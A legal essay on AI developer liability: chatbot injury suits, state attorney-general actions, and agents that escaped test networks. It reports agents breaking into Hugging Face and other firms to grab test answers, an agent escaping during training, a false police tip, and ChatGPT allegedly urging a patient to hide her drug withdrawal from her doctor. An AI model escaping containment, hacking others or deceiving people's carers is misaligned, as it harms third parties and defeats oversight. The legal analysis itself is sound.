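Section 230 is a weak defense for a chatbot because the model itself writes the answers. The law covers other people's content, and it counts anyone even partly responsible for creating information as its provider. A developer could reply that its model only recombines text that other people wrote, in response to a user's prompt. That seems a poor description of a chatbot that composes a new message for a particular person, though it might fit a search tool that quotes a website word for word. OpenAI has raised Section 230 in its defense, but TNW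 reports that courts have rejected that argument for chatbots.

Social media plaintiffs had to find a way around Section 230 because users write most of the posts, so they sued over features such as endless feeds and notifications. On June 9, 2026, the judge in the K.G.M. case upheld the verdict, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content she saw. Meta said it expected to win on appeal, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*.

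### Whether its output is protected speech

The First Amendment limits lawsuits as well as statutes. In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), the Supreme Court held that a state punishes speech when its courts award damages for it, and that fear of large awards would discourage people from speaking.

Developers can also rely on Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons, in which the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable after two people relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* ate a poisonous species in 1988 and needed liver transplants. The court reasoned that a book's paper and binding are a product but its ideas are not, and that authors might avoid useful subjects if they had to pay for every error. Another appeals court rejected a mother's suit against the maker of Dungeons & Dragons, which she blamed for her son's suicide, because the alleged harm came from the game's stories.

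In Garcia, Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The case settled before she returned to the question.

A chatbot does several kinds of work, and Winter fits some of them much better than others:

- Answering factual questions. A person who asks which mushrooms are safe to eat is using the chatbot as an encyclopedia, so Winter fits well.
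- Keeping someone company. A human-like personality, a memory for intimate details and constant flattery are choices about how the chatbot behaves with everyone. A design-defect claim fits these better.
- Making a plan for one person. The Winter judges distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as they would a compass. They suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might also count. A drug schedule for a particular patient resembles a chart more than an encyclopedia.
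- Speaking for a business. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The company was responsible for what it told its customers, so neither theory was needed.

An agent that deletes files or breaks into a computer is doing something other than conveying ideas, so Winter offers its developer little help.

The line between design and content is harder to draw for chatbots than for social media. A judge can consider Instagram's notifications without reading any posts, but a chatbot's flattery appears only in its words. Developers will say that a claim about a "sycophantic design" is a complaint about what the chatbot said. Plaintiffs can answer that the same flattery appears across millions of conversations on unrelated subjects and comes from how the company trained the model.

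### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

Most of the suits against OpenAI in California's state courts are now part of one proceeding. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued by Judge Stephen Murphy on February 3, coordinated twelve cases as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. The plaintiffs who asked for coordination allege that OpenAI fostered dependence on ChatGPT by having it remember personal details, imitate human empathy and prolong conversations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the first eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

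The best-known case is Raine v. OpenAI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. OpenAI replied that he had broken its terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. A jury might take those messages as evidence that OpenAI took care, but it might also conclude that a system able to detect the danger so often should have ended the conversation.

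In four of the first eight cases, the plaintiffs also claim negligence per se, which lets them prove carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a safety law. They rely on California's law against deliberately helping or encouraging a suicide. A violation will be hard to prove, because a chatbot can't commit a crime and the plaintiffs would have to show that people at OpenAI acted deliberately.

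Murphy's order paused all twelve cases until a judge was assigned to manage them. OpenAI supported coordination, while Raine's father opposed it. As of early December 2026, no judge in the proceeding appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product or whether the First Amendment protects its output. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group representing many of the plaintiffs, filed four more suits in October and expects them to join the proceeding, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

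### The Wan complaint, element by element

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Amazon engineer, had epilepsy from the age of 14. Her parents allege that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, drew up a schedule that cut her daily dose of the seizure drug lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero in about 25 days. No doctor had approved it. She took her last dose around February 10, 2026 and reportedly died two days later. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. None of the allegations against OpenAI has been proved in court.

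Duty is probably the easiest element for the parents to prove. OpenAI supplied the chatbot to Wan and has said that more than 300 million people a week ask it about health and wellness. The company could foresee that some of them would act on the answers.

To show breach or defect, the parents rely on OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for how its models should behave. Users could not override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance against giving regulated medical advice had less authority. The parents argue that OpenAI could have set an equally firm limit on medication advice. The difference is useful evidence that OpenAI knew how to write a firm rule and considered where to use one.

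The Model Spec's limit on reproducing song lyrics doesn't prove that a hard limit on medication advice would have worked, because the Spec describes intended behavior and a model can depart from it. ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of the nine songs at issue in the GEMA case in Munich. A limit on medication advice could also do more harm. A user who can't get a song's lyrics from ChatGPT can easily find them elsewhere, but a refusal to discuss medication could leave a patient without advice about a dangerous side effect. The parents' case would be stronger if they proposed a narrower rule, such as never writing a schedule for stopping a seizure drug without a doctor.

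They also allege that ChatGPT told Wan not to mention the reduction to her doctor and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed it. This behavior is easier to call a defect than the decision to discuss drugs at all, because no useful medical answer requires it.

OpenAI stresses that ChatGPT Health, its service for medical questions, is no substitute for professional care. Such a general warning would do little to help someone whom the same chatbot was encouraging to hide things from her doctor.

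To prove causation, the parents must show that Wan would probably have stayed on her medication without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI could argue that she already wanted to stop and would have found a schedule for doing so elsewhere. The parents can point to the unusually fast schedule and to the drug level found after her death, which they put at one-fifth of the minimum for effective treatment. Sudden death also occurs in people who take their medication, so experts would have to estimate how much the withdrawal raised the risk. If a jury found Wan partly at fault, California law would reduce the award by her share of the fault.

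**Defenses.** Section 230 should give OpenAI little protection, because ChatGPT wrote the schedule. OpenAI's better defense is to argue that medical advice is speech and that *Winter* protects it even when it is wrong. The parents would answer that the mushroom guide in *Winter* had the same text for every reader, whereas ChatGPT adapted its plan to one patient and kept encouraging her to follow it. OpenAI has called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and noted that it has since discontinued GPT-4o. It removed the model from its consumer app on February 13, the day after Wan reportedly died.

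### Shootings and other harm to people who weren't users

Someone attacked by a ChatGPT user faces an extra obstacle in suing OpenAI. American law generally imposes no duty to protect people from someone else's crime unless there is a special relationship. In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), California's highest court found such a relationship between a therapist and a patient who had threatened to kill a woman, so the therapist had to take reasonable steps to protect her. Plaintiffs would need courts to recognize a similar relationship between a developer and a dangerous user.

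The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, show how developers resist liability to victims. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that a chatbot's maker isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026). A victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct. On November 25, 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the plaintiffs' amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

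The plaintiffs have a stronger argument about foreseeability in the Tumbler Ridge cases. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in the small British Columbia town. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier over troubling conversations but had not told the police. British Columbia, which sued in September, alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police (Varona, 2026, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). If that is true, OpenAI would struggle to argue that nobody saw the danger. The plaintiffs would still have to show that a report would probably have led the police to prevent the shooting.

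*OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that students and teachers announced 30 suits in September, in addition to seven that families had already filed in a federal court in California. OpenAI wants the suits dismissed, arguing that any case belongs in British Columbia. The location matters because Canada caps damages for pain and suffering and its courts rarely award large punitive damages.

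On December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the shooter's chat logs, except for passages such as tactical advice about weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had wanted the logs kept secret. The conversations had led to a ban that outsiders learned about only after the deaths, so the lawsuit has already forced more disclosure than California's incident law did.

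A duty to warn could also lead companies that fear lawsuits to report far too many people to the police, because many people write violent fiction or make threats they don't mean. Limiting the duty to threats that trained staff had reviewed and judged credible would reduce this problem, but it could tempt companies to review fewer conversations, unless failing to review them could itself be negligent.

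Courts can sometimes step in before anyone is hurt. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs.

### Suits by state attorneys general

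On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical. They mainly claim that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence and gave dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. They also cite OpenAI's admissions about agents that hacked other companies, and Iowa brought a separate count over how OpenAI tests agents.

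The states' consumer protection suits against OpenAI avoid most of the difficulties that injured people face. A state can win by showing that OpenAI's statements were misleading, without proving that ChatGPT is a product or that it caused a particular death. Section 230 doesn't cover a company's own advertising, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims. But penalties normally go to the state rather than to the people harmed. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that the states also want court orders against misleading safety claims, and that some want OpenAI to delete children's data.

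OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. In August it introduced a version for teenagers, which may weaken a claim that current users are in danger. But Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of its protections don't work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

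Florida sued OpenAI in June on claims of deceptive marketing, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports that the state asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. California's November 2026 suit falls under liability for agents.

Similar suits against Meta ended in August 2026 with an $18 billion settlement that nearly every state joined and that required Meta to add protections for children. The states suing OpenAI may hope for the same result. HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026) reports that Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, which had more than 150 bills before it and had not brought most of them to a committee vote.

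### Laws that would settle whether software is a product

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products. Injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue developers in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about safety or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Companies that use someone else's AI system could be liable if they substantially changed or misused it. The bill would also stop developers from using their terms to waive users' rights and let states keep stronger protections.

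The bill would settle whether a chatbot is a product, but plaintiffs would still have to prove a defect and causation. It also couldn't override the First Amendment, so a developer could still cite Winter. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In 2024 the European Union adopted a new Product Liability Directive that covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and each member state has to write it into its own law. The directive imposes strict liability for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Injury includes medically recognized harm to mental health. Product liability in New York is narrower. It requires physical injury, and a federal judge dismissed claims over gambling addiction for that reason in December 2025.

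The directive also makes the case easier to prove. Once an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causation that the claimant has shown to be likely. A company remains responsible for defects in later updates that it controls, and it can't exclude its liability by contract.

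If a patient in Lyon died in 2027 after following a withdrawal schedule from a newly released chatbot, the family would not have to prove that software is a product, and a French court could order the developer to produce its safety tests. The developer could still argue that the schedule was information, which the directive's preamble says is not a product, giving the content of e-books as an example. European courts will therefore have to decide a question close to the one in Winter. The developer might also avoid liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available, unless the member state has removed that defense.

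The directive does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a companion proposal that would have made it easier to sue over careless use of AI, so those claims depend on each country's ordinary law.

### Whether liability would make models refuse useful questions

FIRE argues that a newspaper can check each sentence before printing it, but a developer can't check every possible answer. A developer that feared lawsuits would therefore block whole subjects, and users would lose help with identifying a cavity, choosing chemicals to clean a bathroom or fixing a leaky roof. People harmed by an answer can sue, but people refused an answer they needed almost never do, so lawsuits push developers toward refusing.

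This fear has a precedent in childhood vaccines. In the 1980s, lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the business, and shortages followed. In 1986 Congress created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured children without requiring proof of fault.

FIRE overstates how far product liability reaches. A plaintiff must prove that the design was defective, and the risk-benefit test counts the chatbot's benefits to other users. A developer whose models refused too many requests would also lose customers to its rivals. The worst behavior alleged in these cases, such as encouraging a patient to deceive her doctor, has no value that a court would need to protect. A company could train its models to avoid it and still have them answer questions about medication.

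The objection is stronger against some remedies that plaintiffs propose. Wan's parents argue that OpenAI could have made prescription guidance off-limits. That would have stopped the schedule, but it would also stop ChatGPT from telling someone with no doctor that two of their drugs are dangerous together. Juries aren't well placed to weigh this tradeoff, because they see the family of the person who died but never meet the people the chatbot helped.

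Courts could reduce the danger by applying Winter to general factual answers and limiting design-defect liability to features such as flattery, emotional dependence and personalized plans. Legislators could go further and protect developers from liability if they follow an independently tested procedure for conversations about medical problems or suicide. Companies would then have a reason to adopt the procedure instead of avoiding these subjects, but they would be protected even if the procedure were weak.

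## Liability for what agents do and for disasters

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It had turned off some of their usual safeguards and believed the test network was closed to the internet. The agents found a way out, inferred that the answers to the test might be on the servers of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and broke in to get them, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack anyone. OpenAI (2026) admitted the break-in on July 21.

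### The attack on Hugging Face and the incidents that followed

The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents gained full control of at least one server and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own and announced it on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on July 19 and told Hugging Face the next day.

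Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the only customer files the agents opened were five data sets apparently connected with the test, and that they read no customer records except technical data about searches. The agents also got into four accounts on other services. Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) lists a customer of Modal Labs, a New York technology company, among the victims.

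OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review records of about 141,000 of its own hacking tests. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations, the earliest in April. The models were meant to attack fictional targets, but a mistake had left them connected to the internet. One model took several hundred rows of data from a real company that shared its fictional target's name. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that another uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and the software stole credentials from a security company that downloaded it. Two of the three victims had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

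Meta reported a similar break-in on August 5, and Google reported one later. Some incidents involved no hacking. In July an Anthropic model practicing tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). The site marked it as spam. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official quoted in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson), said Anthropic found its break-ins only because it went looking, so nobody knows how common they are.

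### Why the law fits these attacks badly

Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test, so no contract settled who would pay for the damage. A company can still sue for negligence without a contract, and experts consulted for The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* thought this was the most likely route. But losses from hacking are often purely financial, and American courts are reluctant to award compensation for these when the parties have no contract. In 2019, California's highest court refused to let businesses near a leaking gas well sue for the income they lost when their customers moved away. Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its property by taking over its servers, but its costs for investigators and lost working time might not count as property damage.

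Hugging Face may never test the point in court. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he had no plans to sue, and in September Nvidia agreed to buy the company. Most of the other victims haven't been named, and each may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit.

Companies may also disagree about who was careless. Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular, an outside firm that ran its test, and Anthropic described a misunderstanding with the company that set up its test environment. A company generally isn't liable for an independent contractor's carelessness. Courts make an exception for unusually dangerous work, though, and testing a model's ability to hack might qualify.

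The obvious law to use against a hacker is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. A plaintiff suing under it over stolen information must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, obtained the information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit considered who "accesses" a computer when an agent does the work. The case was Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Assistant signs in to customers' Amazon accounts and shops for them.

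Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains how the judges applied the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to Perplexity's Assistant. They read "access" as entering a computer system and "whoever" as a person, not a software tool. The Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions. Only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon, so the judges concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help and that Amazon was unlikely to win against Perplexity. They lifted an order that had kept the Assistant out of Amazon accounts. Amazon's claim under California's own hacking law was weak for the same reason.

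This reasoning gives OpenAI limited help in the Hugging Face case, because no customer had asked for the attack and OpenAI ran the agents itself. So OpenAI is the only legal person, a term that includes companies, who could have done the accessing. The judges also left open whether a company could be liable if its agents acted more independently or its servers communicated directly with the victim's.

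Intent is harder to establish, because OpenAI's staff meant the agents to stay inside the test, and no court has decided how to determine intent when a program breaks in without a human's instruction. Schneier asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, which Robert Morris, a graduate student, released as an experiment in 1988 and which crippled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the unauthorized access, even if he had not intended the damage. But Morris deliberately sent his program into other people's computers. OpenAI would be in a similar position only if its staff knew that agents were getting out and let them continue.

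Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that a company could be liable under the recklessness provision of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if it turned off safeguards while leaving its agents with an outside connection. This would be difficult to establish, because the provision applies to someone who intentionally gains access and then recklessly causes damage. The act also does not allow private suits over negligent software design, which is close to what a victim of an escaped agent would want to allege.

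Prosecutors don't seem eager to try. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to the operators of AI agents. Britain may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do serious harm to computers should be a crime there.

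In California, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) tried to get around the problem on September 29 by suing OpenAI for breaking the state's hacking law, alleging that the company knew its agents were out of control. LASST wants a court order to keep the agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST says that, as far as it knows, no agent has hacked it. This seriously weakens its case, because a private party can sue under California's unfair competition law, which LASST relies on, only if it has lost money or property. But the state's highest court held in 2023 that an association's spending to counter an unfair practice can be enough, so LASST may still be able to sue.

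### California's suit against OpenAI

A state attorney general can sue without having suffered a loss. California had concluded that the attack fell below the threshold of its incident-reporting law, but on November 16, 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco under two older and more general laws. He described the attack as one of at least 80 incidents, a figure that comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported 27, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Not all of these incidents were break-ins, because a developer can lose control of an agent without the agent attacking anyone.

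Bonta's public nuisance claim concerns the danger to Californians in general. A public nuisance affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains, and the court weighs the harm against the social value of the conduct. The traditional examples are polluted rivers and blocked roads, but California's local governments also sued companies under this theory for promoting lead paint decades earlier, and settled in 2019 for $305 million.

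The state argues that unsafe testing led to break-ins and that the testing's possible harm outweighs its value. Bonta's office cites the risk of attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks, but so far the damage has fallen on a small number of organizations. The state has to show that a danger to everyone else is already a nuisance. Courts sometimes act before anyone is hurt, for instance against someone who stores explosives near houses, but a judge would want good evidence that the agents could cause harm on that scale. The state will probably rely on OpenAI's own statements as evidence. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", and it had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

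The unfair competition claim looks stronger. The state needs to prove only that a business practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. "Fraudulent" here means likely to mislead the public, so the state doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to deceive or that a particular person was fooled. The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight of its tests while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that OpenAI admitted, after the Hugging Face attack, that it didn't monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This claim doesn't depend on who "accessed" Hugging Face or on what the agents intended. OpenAI may reply that its promises were general descriptions of its aims and that the First Amendment protects them, so their exact wording will matter.

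OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. It points to the technical report it published, the independent report it commissioned and the safeguards it has added since July. It also says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that the state disputes this, citing an agent's break-in to an Australian government health statistics portal in June. OpenAI can fairly question Bonta's choice of whom to sue, but similar failures at other companies are a poor defense. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them, because a whole industry can be careless. Hand's rule comes from negligence law, but a judge could reason the same way about unfair practices.

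The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's cooperation with the investigation. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, 2026). OpenAI says it briefed the attorney general's office several times. No court had ruled on any of the allegations by early December.

**What the state could win.** California wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models, return money gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Giving up profits may have little effect on OpenAI because it is losing money. If each of the 80 incidents counted once against each of the two OpenAI entities the state has named, the penalty would be at most $400,000, which OpenAI takes in about every five minutes. California judges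 can instead count each misleading communication as a violation, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants.

The order to change OpenAI's practices would matter more. In September, after the company had tightened its security, an agent allegedly got out during training and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two hours until people stepped in. A judge could require such runs to stop automatically. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted by Myrow, says the suit could also force OpenAI to produce a fuller account of what happened. The public may not see that account if the parties settle before trial.

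### When the harm is larger than the company can pay

OpenAI could easily pay for all the damage its agents are known to have done in July, but a much worse attack could cost more than any company owns. Suppose a developer's work carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion in harm. The expected harm, which is the chance multiplied by the loss, is $2 billion a year. If the company could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, it would expect to pay only $100 million a year in damages, or 5% of the expected harm.

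The gap changes which precautions a company has a financial reason to take. A safety program that cost $500 million a year and halved the risk would save society $1 billion a year but save the company only $50 million in expected damages, so a company that considered only its liability wouldn't buy it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell, because a court can't collect more than the defendant has. The problem gets worse as the possible disaster grows. If the disaster did $20 trillion of harm, the same company would expect to pay only 0.5% of it.

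A frontier developer's market value may also be much higher than the damages it could pay, since investors would sell its shares after a catastrophe. But the calculation leaves out the company's leaders, who would lose their jobs and reputations in a disaster and might be among its victims.

### Strict liability

Courts or legislatures could extend strict liability from defective products to any harm that a developer's models cause. American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. They ask whether the activity remains highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon.

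The legal argument for treating frontier AI as abnormally dangerous depends on whether careful developers can prevent these incidents. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack a predictable result of OpenAI's culture, which is an argument about carelessness because it suggests that a better-run company would have avoided the attack. OpenAI's reply, that every major developer has the same problem, is better evidence for strict liability. If even the leading companies can't control their agents, outsiders bear a risk that reasonable care doesn't remove.

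Strict liability would help victims because they wouldn't have to show which precaution the company had missed, so they could win even if nobody outside the company understood how its tests worked. It would also give developers a reason to invent precautions that courts don't yet know about, and to run fewer dangerous tests.

However, strict liability does little about limited assets, and Shavell showed that it can even work worse than negligence when a company can't pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose the company that can pay $100 billion could halve its risk with a safety program costing $80 million a year. Under strict liability, the program would cut its expected damages from $100 million a year to $50 million, so the company wouldn't buy it. Under negligence, if courts regard the program as reasonable care, a company that has it owes nothing after an accident. The program would then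 save the company the full $100 million, so the company would buy it. This works only if a court could tell after an accident that the program was missing, which would be much easier if the company had to publish its safety measures.

### Punitive damages for disasters that nobody could pay for

A company that causes a catastrophe cannot be made to pay for all the harm afterward. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposed charging the company for the risk earlier, when it causes a smaller harm that it can afford to pay for. A court would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, to reflect the uninsurable disaster that the same conduct might have caused.

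Suppose an escaped agent does $1 million in damage, and the practices that let it out carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $2 trillion disaster. If the company could pay at most $100 billion, $1.9 trillion of that harm would go unpaid. Multiplying the unpaid harm by its probability gives punitive damages of $190 million, which gives the company a reason to fix those practices before a disaster happens. If several victims sue over the same practices, the courts have to divide the $190 million among them, or the company will pay for the same risk several times.

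The Hugging Face attack is close to the kind of case Weil has in mind, because it did limited damage and was a warning of something worse. But the proposal needs a plaintiff, and Hugging Face doesn't plan to sue. Existing law also conflicts with the proposal. Weil would award punitive damages even if nobody was malicious or reckless, but California allows them only if the victim proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the victim's loss would be constitutional, and the award in this example is 190 times the loss. In 2007 it added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who aren't part of the case.

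The other difficulty is estimating the 1 in 10,000 probability. Juries have no data on disasters that have never occurred, and expert witnesses could honestly disagree by a factor of a thousand, so the award could be anywhere from $190,000 to $190 million. A legislature could avoid the constitutional limits on punitive damages by charging developers a fee for risk, but it would need the same estimate.

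### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. Nearly every American state requires drivers to carry insurance for a similar reason, since many couldn't pay for a serious crash. Developers would pay premiums every year, before any disaster, and an insurer that has to cover the loss has a reason to inspect the developer. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company sent inspectors to examine the boilers it insured.

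AI insurers, though, can't estimate risk from past catastrophes the way boiler insurers could from past explosions. In 2025 insurers including Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies, so developers might not find enough coverage to buy. The entire American property and casualty insurance industry has roughly $1 trillion in capital to cover unexpected losses of every kind, half of what the $2 trillion disaster would require. Insurance could cover harm in the billions and perhaps the tens of billions. A law requiring much more coverage than that would in effect forbid frontier development, and a legislature that wants to forbid it should say so openly.

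### The nuclear industry's capped scheme

The United States faced this problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when companies were unwilling to build reactors because an accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability and arranged compensation for victims. The operator of a large power plant must now buy $500 million in private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. In a serious accident the operator gives up most of its defenses, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. If damages exceed the limit, any further compensation depends on Congress.

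The shared fund gives each nuclear operator a reason to care how the others behave. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up an institute that sends experts to inspect its members' plants. Frontier developers could do something similar, and they understand one another's systems better than any insurer does. But there are few of them, and five companies that could each pay at most $100 billion would all go bankrupt while covering only a quarter of a $2 trillion loss.

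A cap also makes the original problem worse. If a developer's liability stopped at $16 billion, it would expect to pay $16 million a year, less than 1% of the $2 billion the risk costs society. The Los Angeles Times reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI companies were asking for a liability exemption and that he opposed it. The nuclear cap is defensible only because victims get quick payment without proof of fault in return, and an AI cap without that would shift the loss to them.

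Removing a cap on liability doesn't ensure that a company can pay. Japan sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but at the time of the 2011 Fukushima accident it required only ¥120 billion in insurance. Compensation for the accident has passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much. The government had to provide the funds, which Tepco (the plant's operator) and other power companies are repaying over decades.

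### Proof, and harm that no payment can repair

All these schemes require proof of which company's model caused the harm. The proof is unusually good in the Hugging Face case, because the victim had detailed records and OpenAI admitted responsibility, but two of Anthropic's three victims didn't know they had been attacked. An agent can also disguise its activity, and a criminal may use several companies' models for one crime. If a model with published weights was involved, its developer may have no records at all.

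Courts have sometimes eased the burden of proving who caused an injury. In 1948 California's highest court heard the case of a man who had been shot by one of two careless hunters and couldn't tell which. It held each hunter liable unless he could prove he hadn't fired the shot. In 1980 the same court let women harmed by a drug that many companies had made in identical form seek damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. A judge could apply the hunters' rule to two developers whose agents were both in a damaged network. Market share would be a poor guide to who caused a cyberattack, because companies' models and safeguards differ. A more useful rule would require developers to keep records of what their agents do, and presume that a company caused the harm if it had destroyed its records.

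The RAND report *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024) concludes that American developers already face considerable liability, especially if they neglect the industry's leading safety practices. It finds that liability is much less certain when a developer followed those practices and still caused a disaster, or when a criminal misused its model, and the answers may differ from state to state. That uncertainty could make a cautious company more careful, but it also lets a reckless one hope to escape liability. The report suggests that developers and policymakers publish better safety procedures so that courts can compare a company's conduct with them. This would strengthen negligence claims without new liability law.

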